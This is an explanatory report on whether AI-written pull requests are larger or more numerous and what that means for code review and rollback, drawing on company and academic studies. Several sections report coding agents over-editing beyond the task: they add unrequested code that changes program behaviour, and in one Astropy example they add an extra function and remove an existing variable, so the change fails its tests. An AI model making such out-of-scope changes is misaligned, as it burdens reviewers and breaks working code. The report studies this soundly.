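# Large AI-Written Pull Requests: Effects on Code Review and Rollback

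## What are pull requests, code review and rollback?

A pull request (PR) is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they join a project's shared code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the changes and decides whether to accept them. If a change does harm once it is live, engineers can do a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version. Software teams developed these practices for code written by people, but much new code now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and can open the pull request themselves.

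### The life of a small change

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes typed in lower case, and a developer wants to fix this. The shop's source code is kept in a repository, which holds every file and the history of its changes. The developer creates a branch, a separate version of the code that can be changed without affecting anyone else's work, and adds one line that converts the customer's entry to capitals and a test to confirm that it works. The developer then saves both edits as a commit, a recorded step in the branch's history.

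Next the developer opens a pull request, which on the code-hosting site GitHub is a proposal to merge one branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows the description, the commits, the results of automated checks and the changed files, where reviewers can comment line by line. Meta calls a pull request a diff, which elsewhere means only the display of added and removed lines. Changeset size is the number of lines, files or services a pull request changes. The discount fix changes perhaps a dozen lines in two files.

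Automated checks usually run before a person reviews the change. Tests run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer, while other checks confirm that the program still builds or scan it for security holes. Google's book on software engineering describes checks that run before a change reaches any reviewer and send failures back to the author. A colleague then reads the change, may ask why it does not also strip stray spaces, and approves it once the author has answered or revised it. A change at Google needs three approvals: one from another engineer who finds the code correct and easy to understand, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone qualified in Google's style for that programming language. Usually one person can give all three.

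Review latency is the time from opening a pull request to its approval or merge. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016 and found that the whole review took a median of under four hours. Earlier research found medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours for AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft projects. More than 80% of the Google changes needed at most one round of comments.

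Once a pull request is approved, the developer can merge it (Meta's engineers say "land" it), which adds its changes to the shared code. Some teams don't require approval. The no-review rate is the share of merged pull requests that no person reviewed.

The shop's customers get the fix only at deployment, when the company installs the new version on its servers. The steps around deployment vary. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small PR rule*, a post from a company that sells incident-management software, lists a written rollout plan, a written rollback plan, a trial on staging (a private copy of the live system), a place in the deployment queue and a final check in production (the live system). Automated monitoring then tracks errors, response times and, in this shop, failed checkouts, and alerts an engineer if the numbers jump.

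### What review is for

Formal code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure with planning, preparation, a group inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. Most companies later replaced the meetings with lighter review through software tools, and people came to want more from review than finding defects.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for review, and 39% gave improving the code. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, most of them small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Six comments raised a high-level defect and five a security problem, while 29% suggested making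 the code tidier or more readable.

The number of comments is a crude measure of code review's value. One comment that stops the shop from charging customers twice matters more than many about variable names, and counts miss the mistakes that authors fix beforehand because they know a colleague will look. Still, the evidence from Google is consistent with the counts. When Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about a recent change they had made, only two said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 called code review at Google valuable.

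They valued review partly because it was educational. The early employee who introduced review at Google told the researchers that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. A reviewer of the discount fix might also question its design, asking whether the shop should capitalise codes when a customer enters them or when staff create them. Afterwards, two people know how discount codes work and share some responsibility for them. Google's book lists this shared ownership and the spread of knowledge among the benefits of review, and ranks comprehensibility above correctness.

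Finding defects is still the hardest part of code review. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said it requires more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files.

AI has begun to change how much code review serves each of these purposes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions on how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 71% said their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Most (62%) also felt that review offered fewer chances to mentor, while 19% disagreed.

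People now disagree about whether humans need to review code at all. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human review, and cites research at Microsoft in which reviews rarely caught deep logic errors. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to agents, while the Debian operating-system project and the security organisation OWASP require it for every pull request.

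### Why teams kept changes small

Batch size is the amount of change that a team reviews, merges or releases at once, and the long-standing advice is to keep it small. Google's *Small CLs* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a proposed change) describes 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large. The number of files also matters. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. Reviewers may reject a change solely because it is too large.

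Google's engineers mostly kept their changes small. In Sadowski and colleagues' data, the median change altered 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Earlier research at other companies found medians ranging from 44 lines at AMD to 263 at Lucent.

Part of the reason is that small changes get reviewed faster. Developers at Google waited a median of less than an hour for first comments on a small change and about five hours on a very large one. A small change also leaves fewer places to look when a bug turns up. If it is self-contained as well, it is easier to remove because there is less to untangle. According to Google's book, developers there start to depend on new code very soon after it merges, so removing a change can break whatever they have since built on it.

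Keeping pull requests small has drawbacks, some of which Google acknowledges. A string of small changes can be harder to understand as a whole, and some changes are hard to split. For example, according to a Google Testing Blog sheet, changing one argument in a widely used function may mean editing dozens of files at once. One common compromise is stacked pull requests, a chain of small ones in which each builds on the one before.

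Rootly dropped its rule that pull requests should be small. Its engineers argue that a 200-line pull request that makes an irreversible change to the database is more dangerous than a 3,000-line feature behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off in a running system without a new deployment. They have a fair point about safe release, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can read 3,000 lines carefully.

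### Repositories, services and deployment

How much code one pull request can change depends on how a company divides its code into repositories. Some companies keep nearly all of it in one shared repository. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) describes Google's, which then held about a billion files, and lists atomic changes, which go in all at once or not at all, among its benefits. One commit can alter a function and every piece of code that calls it. A company with a separate repository for each program needs a pull request in every repository the change affects, and has to merge them in a workable order. The same job might therefore be one pull request of 40 files at a company with a shared repository and eight pull requests of five files each at a company with separate ones, which complicates comparing pull request sizes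 between companies.

Google's *Large-Scale Changes* reports that the company long ago stopped making sweeping changes in a single commit. It raises the questions of how many people would have to review such a commit and whether anyone could roll it back.

The way a company divides its software also affects how much it must redeploy after a change. A monolith is a single program, so a team must rebuild and deploy all of it after any change. *Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014) helped define the alternative, which is to build an application from small programs, called microservices, that communicate over a network and that a team can deploy one at a time. The shop might have one service for the cart, another for discounts and a third for payments. The lower-case fix would change only the discount service. A new format for messages between the cart and discount services would affect both,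 and Lewis and Fowler acknowledge that such interface changes need coordination.

Merging therefore changes the stored code, but the running code doesn't change until the new version is deployed. One merge can update the code for both the cart and discount services at once, but the two deployments may happen minutes or days apart. In between, the new version of one service has to work with the old version of the other.

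A feature flag adds a further step, because the new code can be on every server before customers see any effect. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #87*, from Google engineers, recommends experiments that turn a change on for a small part of each application, because a central team can then undo it for everyone. Such a trial limits the blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users a faulty change can harm.

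### Revert, rollback and roll forward

If the discount fix breaks one partner's codes because they contain lower-case letters, the shop's engineers can respond in three ways.

- A revert is a new code change that cancels an earlier one: the developer opens a pull request that deletes the capitalising line.
- A rollback returns the running system to an earlier version: the engineer on call reinstalls yesterday's version of the discount service.
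- To roll forward is to repair the fault with a further change: the developer adds an exception for the partner's codes and deploys again.

Reverts and rollbacks are easy to confuse, and Google's book uses "rollback" for what most developers call a revert. A revert doesn't help customers until someone deploys it. A rollback helps them immediately but leaves the faulty code in the repository, where the next deployment can release it again, so engineers often need both.

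Teams also differ in which response they try first. Glazkov (2023) describes projects where an engineer on "sheriff" duty watches for breakages, takes out the suspect change and can block all new merges until it is removed. The person who wrote the change then has to work out what went wrong. At Google, a revert takes seconds to create but still needs a review.

### Three kinds of AI coding tool

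Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. An interactive agent takes on a whole task. For example, if a developer asks it to make a program accept lower-case discount codes, it searches the repository, edits the files and runs the tests. The developer watches, corrects it and decides what to submit. Agents can also work unattended and open pull requests themselves. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who writes detailed plans, leaves 20 to 30 agents to carry them out, sometimes for hours, and ships around 40 pull requests a day.

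An AI-written pull request is one whose code comes mostly from an AI tool, whether a person or an agent submitted it. How much human attention the code gets before review depends on the tool. An author using autocomplete has at least glanced at every line, but when an agent works unattended, the reviewer may be "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", as a developer quoted by Osmani put it. Findings about one kind of tool may therefore not hold for another. The definition is also hard to apply, since some of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to say how much of a given pull request was the work of AI.

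### The claim about size

Osmani argues that code review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could produce it. Agents now produce code faster than engineers can read it. A related claim, widely circulated since the security vendor Apiiro published its study *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), is that AI concentrates changes into fewer, larger merges, which weakens review and makes faults harder to reverse.

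Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, because any part could be false while the others are true. Pull requests could become both larger and more numerous. Engineers could quickly switch off a large change that reviewers struggled to review, and a ten-line change could delete data that a rollback can't restore.

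## Are AI-written pull requests fewer and larger?

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell tools for securing or measuring code, and the rest from a handful of academic studies. Apiiro found fewer pull requests, but the other studies that counted them found more. The results on size are harder to reconcile, with estimates of growth ranging from almost nothing to a doubling in one year.

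### Apiiro's study

Apiiro reported that developers who used AI assistants made three to four times more commits than those who didn't, while the number of pull requests fell by nearly a third. It concluded that developers were grouping their commits into fewer pull requests, each "significantly larger in scope" and touching more files and services. If both figures describe the same developers, the average pull request contained roughly 4.5 to 6 times as many commits.

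The number of commits in a pull request doesn't show how much code it held, because a commit can contain one line or a thousand. The text of Apiiro's report gives no number of lines, files or services per pull request, before or after. The baseline is also unclear, because the commit figure compares AI users with non-users, while the word "fell" suggests that the pull request figure compares two dates.

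Accounts of the sample also conflict. Apiiro describes several thousand developers using a variety of assistants in tens of thousands of repositories "across Fortune 50 enterprises", and IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos, but creating ‘timebombs’* (2025) also refers to several companies. But SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025), published the same day as the study, describes a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers, 62,000 repositories and one assistant, GitHub Copilot. The difference matters because one company's count of pull requests can drop for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new rule about when to open one.

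Apiiro has a commercial interest in the result, since the report recommends its security software to companies adopting AI assistants. Its other publications are also hard to reconcile with a fall in pull requests. Six months earlier, *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025), by Apiiro's product manager, reported that pull requests across dozens of enterprises were up 70% since the third quarter of 2022, while the number of developers was up 20%. That is about 42% more pull requests per developer, and Nussbaum credited AI with the surge. *More Code = Wider Attack Surface* (Nussbaum, 2026), a later analysis of one Fortune 500 company, found only 18% more commits per working session with Copilot.

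### Companies where both number and size grew

The most detailed study of a single company found that the number of pull requests per developer rose. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

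Pull requests at this company got bigger, even though a target like that gives developers a reason to open more of them, which is easy to do by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

AI may not account for the whole increase in pull requests. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of that also came from AI. They also found that early adopters had opened far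 more pull requests than their coworkers even before they used AI. A plain comparison of users with non-users, like the one behind Apiiro's figure for commits, would have included that gap in the estimated effect of the tools.

AI's effect on the size of pull requests is less certain than its effect on their number. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written had a median of 66 lines, against 41 for the others, but developers may have given AI the bigger jobs. In a strict comparison between developers in the same month, starting to use AI raised the lines in a developer's average pull request by about 12%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a looser model, which adds the effect of long and heavy use but doesn't control for each month, the estimated effect of AI is to nearly double the size of pull requests.

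Data from many companies also shows pull requests growing in both size and number. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), a report by the engineering analytics company Faros, draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. In the high-use quarters, the average pull request was 51.3% larger in lines and 59.7% larger in files, and developers merged 16.2% more pull requests. The company's 2025 report, based on more than 10,000 developers, found pull requests 154% larger and 98% more numerous. Faros warns that the two reports cover different samples, so the lower figures for 2026 don't show that growth has slowed.

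Faros's method has two weaknesses. Most teams probably used AI most heavily toward the end of the two years, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed during that time. Faros also published only the measures that correlated significantly with AI use, so the report would omit any measure that AI did not affect.

DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) tracked one group of more than 400 companies from July 2025 to June 2026. The median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72, an increase of 64%, which is less than the near doubling in the title. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, attributes the growth to AI's wordiness, because developers' estimates of the share of code that AI wrote rose from 27.4% to 51.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The study had no comparison group, so only the timing connects the two trends.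 DX's Houck later wrote in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) that AI was also raising the number of pull requests, but the analysis Houck cites has figures only for size.

### Meta's doubling

Meta reports the fastest growth in diff size of any company. Lines per human-landed diff rose 105.9% in a year, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Diffs per developer rose 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to coding agents.

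The first figure covers only "human-landed" diffs, which makes it harder to interpret. Meta's RADAR system reviews and merges low-risk diffs without a person. If it took over many small diffs that people used to land, the average size of the remaining diffs would rise even if no diff had grown. For example, suppose people land eight diffs of 20 lines and two of 300, for an average of 76 lines. If RADAR takes over four of the small ones, the average for the other six rises to about 113 lines.

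Automated landing may well have inflated Meta's figure, but it would be surprising if it accounted for the whole doubling. Even if the removed diffs contained no lines, 51% of the diffs would have to leave the human-landed group to raise its average by 105.9%. Real diffs contain lines, so the true share would have to be higher. RADAR is large enough to matter, having landed more than 331,000 diffs, but it chooses them by risk, not length. It can approve large mechanical changes, such as the removal of dead code, and taking those out of the human-landed group would lower its average. Many of RADAR's diffs also come from bots, and those that add to people's work rather than replacing some of it don't affect the human average.

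### Comparing assisted and unassisted pull requests

LinearB, also a seller of engineering analytics, compared the sizes of pull requests written with and without AI. Its annual *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ’26* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. The median was 26 lines for pull requests written without AI, 96 for those a developer wrote with AI's help and 89 for those an agent opened itself. A quarter of unassisted pull requests exceeded 157 lines, compared with 408 for AI-assisted ones and 293 for those opened by agents.

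These gaps are wide, but they don't show that AI made any given change bigger. As people use AI for most new features, the changes they still write by hand may increasingly be small corrections, which would lower the unassisted median regardless of how AI affected the size of other changes. LinearB cautions that its correlations don't establish causes.

Its AI-assisted commits, however, were smaller, averaging 273 lines and about four files, compared with 498 lines and seven or eight files for unassisted commits. Developers who use AI seem to commit their work in smaller steps, which is another reason not to treat Apiiro's extra commits as a measure of extra code.

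### Studies that found little growth in size

An economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), found that pull requests barely grew in size. It used data from another analytics company, Jellyfish, to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents. The August version estimates that agents raised lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. A November revision covers 655 firms and puts the increases at 44% and 35.7%, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

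In the revision, dividing the 1.44-fold increase in lines by the 1.357-fold increase in pull requests gives 1.06, which implies that each pull request contained about 6% more lines. The August figures give the same result. This calculation is approximate because a ratio of two average effects can differ from the average effect on the ratio, but only a large error could make growth of 50% or 100% look like 6%.

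Jellyfish's own analysis, *Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, found somewhat more growth. It plots the average number of added lines per pull request against AI use, with one point for each company and week. The fitted line rises from 74.8 added lines with no AI use to 88.4 with full use, an increase of 18.2%. Companies in the top quarter for AI use changed 9.4% more lines per pull request than those in the bottom quarter, but almost the same number of files (3.9 against 3.8). Chen and Stratton also used Jellyfish's data, so their result and this one are not independent evidence. An earlier Jellyfish analysis had associated full adoption with 113% more pull requests.

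### Open-source projects

In open-source projects, coding agents' pull requests are often smaller than people's. Researchers have studied this with AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests from agents such as OpenAI Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people and found that people's tended to change more lines and files.

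Cliff's delta measures the size of this gap. It is calculated over all possible pairs of one human and one agent pull request, as the share of pairs in which the human one is larger minus the share in which the agent one is larger. A value of 0 means neither group tends to be larger, and 1 means every human pull request is larger than every agent one. The result was 0.32 for changed lines and 0.45 for files. Ignoring ties, the human pull request changed more lines in about 66% of pairs and touched more files in about 72%.

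A small number of agent pull requests must still have contained a huge number of commits. Human pull requests usually had more commits than agents' did, but the study's totals work out to an average of about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one. The study may have missed some of the largest pull requests, because it covered only merged ones and dropped those for which GitHub couldn't supply the complete changes.

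In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied popular Python projects from the same dataset. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that most differences were small in practice. They also found that developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may explain why the results were modest in size.

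A study of individual GitHub developers seems to show enormous growth instead. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool, and matched each with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The version of 27 May 2026 estimates that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together multiplied a developer's lines of code by 17.3, files touched by 3.9, pull requests by 2.5 and published releases by 1.3.

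The division that gave 6% for Chen and Stratton's firms gives a factor of nearly seven here. This doesn't reliably show that pull requests grew, because GitHub lets people add code directly to their own projects, and many of the extra lines may never have been in a pull request. The effects were also largest among the least active developers, for whom a single AI-generated app could contain far more code than they had ever written before. The study's 150% rise in the number of pull requests is more useful evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes them rarer.

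### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Source | Comparison | Number of pull requests | Lines per pull request | Files per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | Unclear: AI users with non-users, or two dates | Down nearly a third | Up, no figure | Up, no figure |
| He and colleagues | One company, early 2025 with April 2026 | +109% per developer | Median +74%, mean +16% | No change |
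| Faros | Each team's lowest and highest AI use | +16% per developer | Mean +51% | +60% |
| DX | The same companies, July 2025 with June 2026 | No figure | Median +64% | No figure |
| Adams and colleagues | Meta, year on year | +51% per developer | +106%, human-landed only | No figure |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms before and after adopting agents (August version) | +23% | About +6%, by division | No figure |
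| Jellyfish | No AI use with full use | +113% | Mean +18%, added lines only | +2%, bottom to top quarter |

One cause of disagreement is the choice between a median and a mean. He and colleagues report the median pull request size, but the mean can be calculated from their monthly totals per developer. A developer changed 5,246 lines a month across 21.2 pull requests in early 2025, or 247 lines each, and 12,505 lines across 43.4 pull requests in April 2026, or 288 each. The mean rose by 16%, while the median rose by 74%.

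An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a team merges five pull requests of 5, 10, 35, 100 and 1,100 lines. The median is 35 and the mean is 250. A year later, the team's five pull requests contain 15, 40, 61, 120 and 1,200 lines. The median has risen 74%, to 61, but the mean has risen only 15%, to 287, because the largest pull request contains most of the lines and grew only 9%. DX's 64% and Chen and Stratton's 6% could therefore both be right, even about the same companies. The median is a better guide than the mean to the size of pull request a reviewer usually opens, but a worse guide to the total amount of code to read.

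Generated or copied files can also skew the mean. Many projects keep a generated list of the exact version of every library they use, and updating it can change thousands of lines. Some copy whole libraries into their own repository. He et al. found that a few pull requests of this kind dominated their totals, so they capped the size of the largest 1% before adding them up. A study that skips this step can find a large rise or fall in average size that doesn't reflect how much code reviewers have to read.

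This can't explain why Faros found so much more growth than Jellyfish, since both used means and Faros removed outliers. Part of the reason may be that Faros followed the same teams over time, whereas Jellyfish's quarters contain different mixes of companies. If companies that were slow to adopt AI already wrote larger pull requests, a comparison across companies would understate the growth within each one.

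The kind of tool matters too. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data, so its results describe people who submitted code they had written with AI. The AIDev studies describe pull requests that agents produced, often for narrow tasks. That said, a simple rule that assistants produce large changes and agents small ones doesn't hold. In LinearB's data agents' pull requests were far larger than unassisted ones, and Chen and Stratton's figures for the older assistants, a 12% rise in lines and 5% in pull requests, imply about the same growth in size as their figures for agents. (Neither of the assistant estimates was statistically significant.)

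### "Fewer" and "larger" as separate claims

The number of pull requests has generally increased with AI use. Faros, Meta, Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton, He and colleagues, and Demirer and colleagues all found increases, in samples ranging from one company to more than 100,000 individual developers. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found that they produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Apiiro may be right that pull requests decreased at one large company, but there is little sign of a decrease elsewhere.

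The typical pull request in a company has grown, but it is still not large. The latest medians, 61 lines at the company in He and colleagues' study and 72 across DX's companies, are below the 100 lines that Google's guidance calls usually reasonable. It is still uncertain how much of the growth AI caused. In many open-source projects, agents' pull requests tend to be smaller than those written by people.

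Reviewers may most notice the increase in very large pull requests. At He and colleagues' company, the share with at least 500 lines rose from 10% to 14%, and each developer also opened twice as many pull requests overall. The averages suggest that a developer went from about two of these large pull requests a month to about six. Most of that increase came from developers opening more pull requests, so Apiiro's account, in which AI "concentrates change" into fewer merges, is largely the reverse of what happened at this company.

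Size in lines is also a poor measure of how widely a change spreads. Files per pull request stayed between five and six at the company He and colleagues studied, and hardly differed between Jellyfish's heavy and light users of AI, but Faros found a 60% rise. There is almost no data on the number of services each pull request touches, which matters most for the blast radius of a merge. Apiiro asserts that this number rose but gives no count. The closest substitute is Faros's finding that developers worked in 11.7% more repositories a month, but they can do that through several small pull requests, each confined to one service.

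## Why do coding agents produce large changes?

Coding agents reduce the effort of writing code, which explains why there is more of it but not why each pull request would be larger. A developer who produces four times as much code could open four times as many pull requests of the old size. Whether they do depends partly on how people give work to agents and what the agents add to it, and partly on how much time and effort it takes to send a change for review.

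### Whole features at once

One developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. Developers also use AI for work they would not otherwise do. Anthropic found that this accounted for 27% of its AI-assisted work, according to an article published by O'Reilly.

If an agent can build a whole feature, splitting the job looks like wasted effort. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, Brodzinski compared two similar projects at the software company Lunar Logic, which shared some engineers. AI mostly supplied autocomplete in the first project, while Claude wrote all the code in the second. The median pull request was 66 lines in the first and 210 in the second, and the share of tiny pull requests fell from one in five to one in twenty, though two projects are too few to rule out other causes. Developers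 could tell Claude to work in smaller pieces, but Brodzinski expects they won't, because it would mean more back-and-forth.

AI tools may also encourage large changes. *Working in small batches*, a guide from the software delivery research programme DORA, describes them as "often optimized for generating large, complete features", but gives no data to support this.

But most people don't seem to request a whole feature in one prompt. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task upfront and refined their requests as they went. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' conversations with agents, only 12.1% of prompts asked for new code, while 18.2% asked for help understanding existing code. A series of small requests can still produce a large pull request, because the changes can accumulate on one branch until the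 developer submits it.

Authors who read their own code have a reason to stop before it reaches 2,000 lines, but that reason weakens when they submit code they haven't read. In *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, Greiler describes changes that an author generates from a short prompt or a pasted ticket and barely checks before review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it had become less common.

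Design discussions have also moved into the pull request. In the same survey, 44% agreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. A prototype takes so little work that a team can debate the design using working code, but the reviewer then has no chance to object until the whole implementation arrives. Nobody has measured how much either habit adds to the size of pull requests.

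### Unrequested code

Agents also write more than developers do for the same task. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 AI repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real Python tasks with tests that show whether a solution works. The median system's successful solutions changed 121.78% more lines than the developers' own. Systems that revised their work repeatedly or took in a lot of surrounding code tended to produce larger changes, and asking for a minimal change barely helped.

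Most of the extra lines, though, are tests and documentation rather than bloated code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested 18 models on the same tasks and found a similar ratio, with the median model changing 2.33 times as many lines as developers did. They then removed each block of code in turn and reran the tests to see whether the solution still worked. Tests made up 61% of the edits the solution didn't need and documentation made up 13%, but they counted every test edit as unneeded. Outside test files, agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines as developers did.

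The added tests caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted. A reviewer may welcome these tests but still has to read them. The mix differed on a second benchmark of longer tasks, mostly building features, where 58% of the extra edits were code.

About 11% of the agents' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than for developers. But tests miss some useful behaviour, and when Goel and colleagues added a stricter check, agents did worse than developers. Unneeded code can also do harm. Of the unneeded blocks they checked, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs that had previously worked. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, and hardly any was left over from debugging, so deleting scratch work at the end would remove very little.

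*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes one such addition. The task was to add one argument to a function that writes tables in Astropy, an astronomy library. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. In a second setup, an AI reviewed the agent's plan and asked what would happen if a user called a separate "read" function. The agent then added that function and removed an existing variable. The resulting 32-line change failed the tests.

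### Duplicated code

Agents sometimes write new functions that duplicate ones a project already has. For *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source project, with every existing function. They used a model that represents code as numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar values. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people.

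The result comes from one project, and a function with a high similarity score isn't necessarily redundant. The study also provides little evidence that duplication makes pull requests much larger. Across a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests, agents added about 24 lines on average and people added about 23.

Agents sometimes duplicate code they have already read, so not seeing the whole repository, the cause given in GitHub's guide, is only part of the explanation. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 chains of five tasks, in which later tasks could build on functions from earlier ones. The instructions encouraged reuse, and the agents read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the chain. By the fifth task, 50.8% of chains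 contained at least one rewritten function, while the share of tests passed had barely changed. The reference solutions came from a model, so the study doesn't show whether human developers would have reused more.

Duplicated code matters more for later work than for the size of the first pull request. A bug in copied logic has to be fixed in every copy, and GitHub warns that agents treat existing duplicates as examples to follow.

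### The economics of batch size

Even if agents wrote no unnecessary code, developers would have a reason to submit larger pull requests. The argument comes from a model that Ford W. Harris developed in 1913 to work out how many units a business should order at a time. Applied to code, it has four quantities:

- D is the number of lines a developer writes per day.
- Q is the number of lines in each pull request.
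- K is the fixed cost of a pull request, such as writing the description, waiting for checks and finding a reviewer.
- h is the cost of leaving one line unmerged for a day, for example because colleagues' changes start to conflict with it.

The developer opens D/Q pull requests a day, at a cost of KD/Q. Unmerged work builds up from zero to Q lines before each submission, so it averages Q/2 lines and costs hQ/2 a day. The total daily cost is therefore:

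KD/Q + hQ/2

Larger pull requests reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the cheapest size:

Q = √(2KD/h)

Suppose a developer writes 100 lines a day, each pull request takes a fixed 20 minutes, and each unmerged line adds 0.4 minutes a day. Pull requests of 100 lines minimize the total time, at 40 minutes a day. Pull requests of 50 or 200 lines would take 50 minutes a day. The table shows what happens when an agent quadruples the developer's output. All the figures are illustrative.

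| Situation | Lines per day | Fixed cost per pull request | Cheapest size | Pull requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 20 minutes | 100 lines | 1 |
| Output quadruples | 400 | 20 minutes | 200 lines | 2 |
| Output quadruples, fixed cost rises ninefold | 400 | 180 minutes | 600 lines | 0.67 |
| Output quadruples, fixed cost falls by three-quarters | 400 | 5 minutes | 100 lines | 4 |

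If only output changes, both the size and the number of pull requests double. If the fixed cost also rises ninefold because review queues lengthen, size rises sixfold and the number falls by a third. As long as h stays the same, growth in output or the fixed cost makes pull requests larger. Their number rises if output grows by the bigger factor and falls if the fixed cost does. Most companies' data shows larger and more numerous pull requests, while Apiiro reported larger and fewer ones.

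Some industry figures are close to the model's prediction. *The State of AI Coding* (2026), by Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, reports that lines of code per developer rose from 4,450 to 14,148, a factor of 3.2. If K and h stayed the same, pull requests should have grown by a factor of about 1.8. Greptile's median pull request grew by a factor of 1.9, from 57 lines to 110. This supports the model only weakly, because the median would also rise if developers handed whole features to agents.

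The model also assumes that whoever chooses the size bears both costs. In practice, the author chooses the size, but the reviewer bears much of the burden of a large change. Authors who ignore that burden will submit pull requests larger than is best for the team.

### How slow review can lead to larger changes

Waiting for review is part of the fixed overhead of each pull request. In *Working together works*, Stepanovic (2025) argues that when the wait gets longer, developers put more into each pull request, just as shoppers add items to an order to justify a delivery fee. In an example from Stepanovic's study of more than 40,000 pull requests, described in InfoQ's *From Async Code Reviews to Co-Creation Patterns*, a 10-minute change waits two hours for review, so waiting takes up 92% of the total time. For a two-hour change with the same wait, the share would be 50%. Developers also start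 new tasks while they wait, and those soon join the same queue.

The study found that waiting time per line rose steeply as pull requests got smaller, partly because dividing any fixed wait by fewer lines gives a larger number. This explains why small pull requests can seem inefficient, but the study doesn't show that developers respond by making bigger ones, and the evidence that they do is mostly anecdotal. For example, in *AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck*, the blogger alexcloudstar describes three teams where longer queues led developers to submit more at once, which lengthened the queues further.

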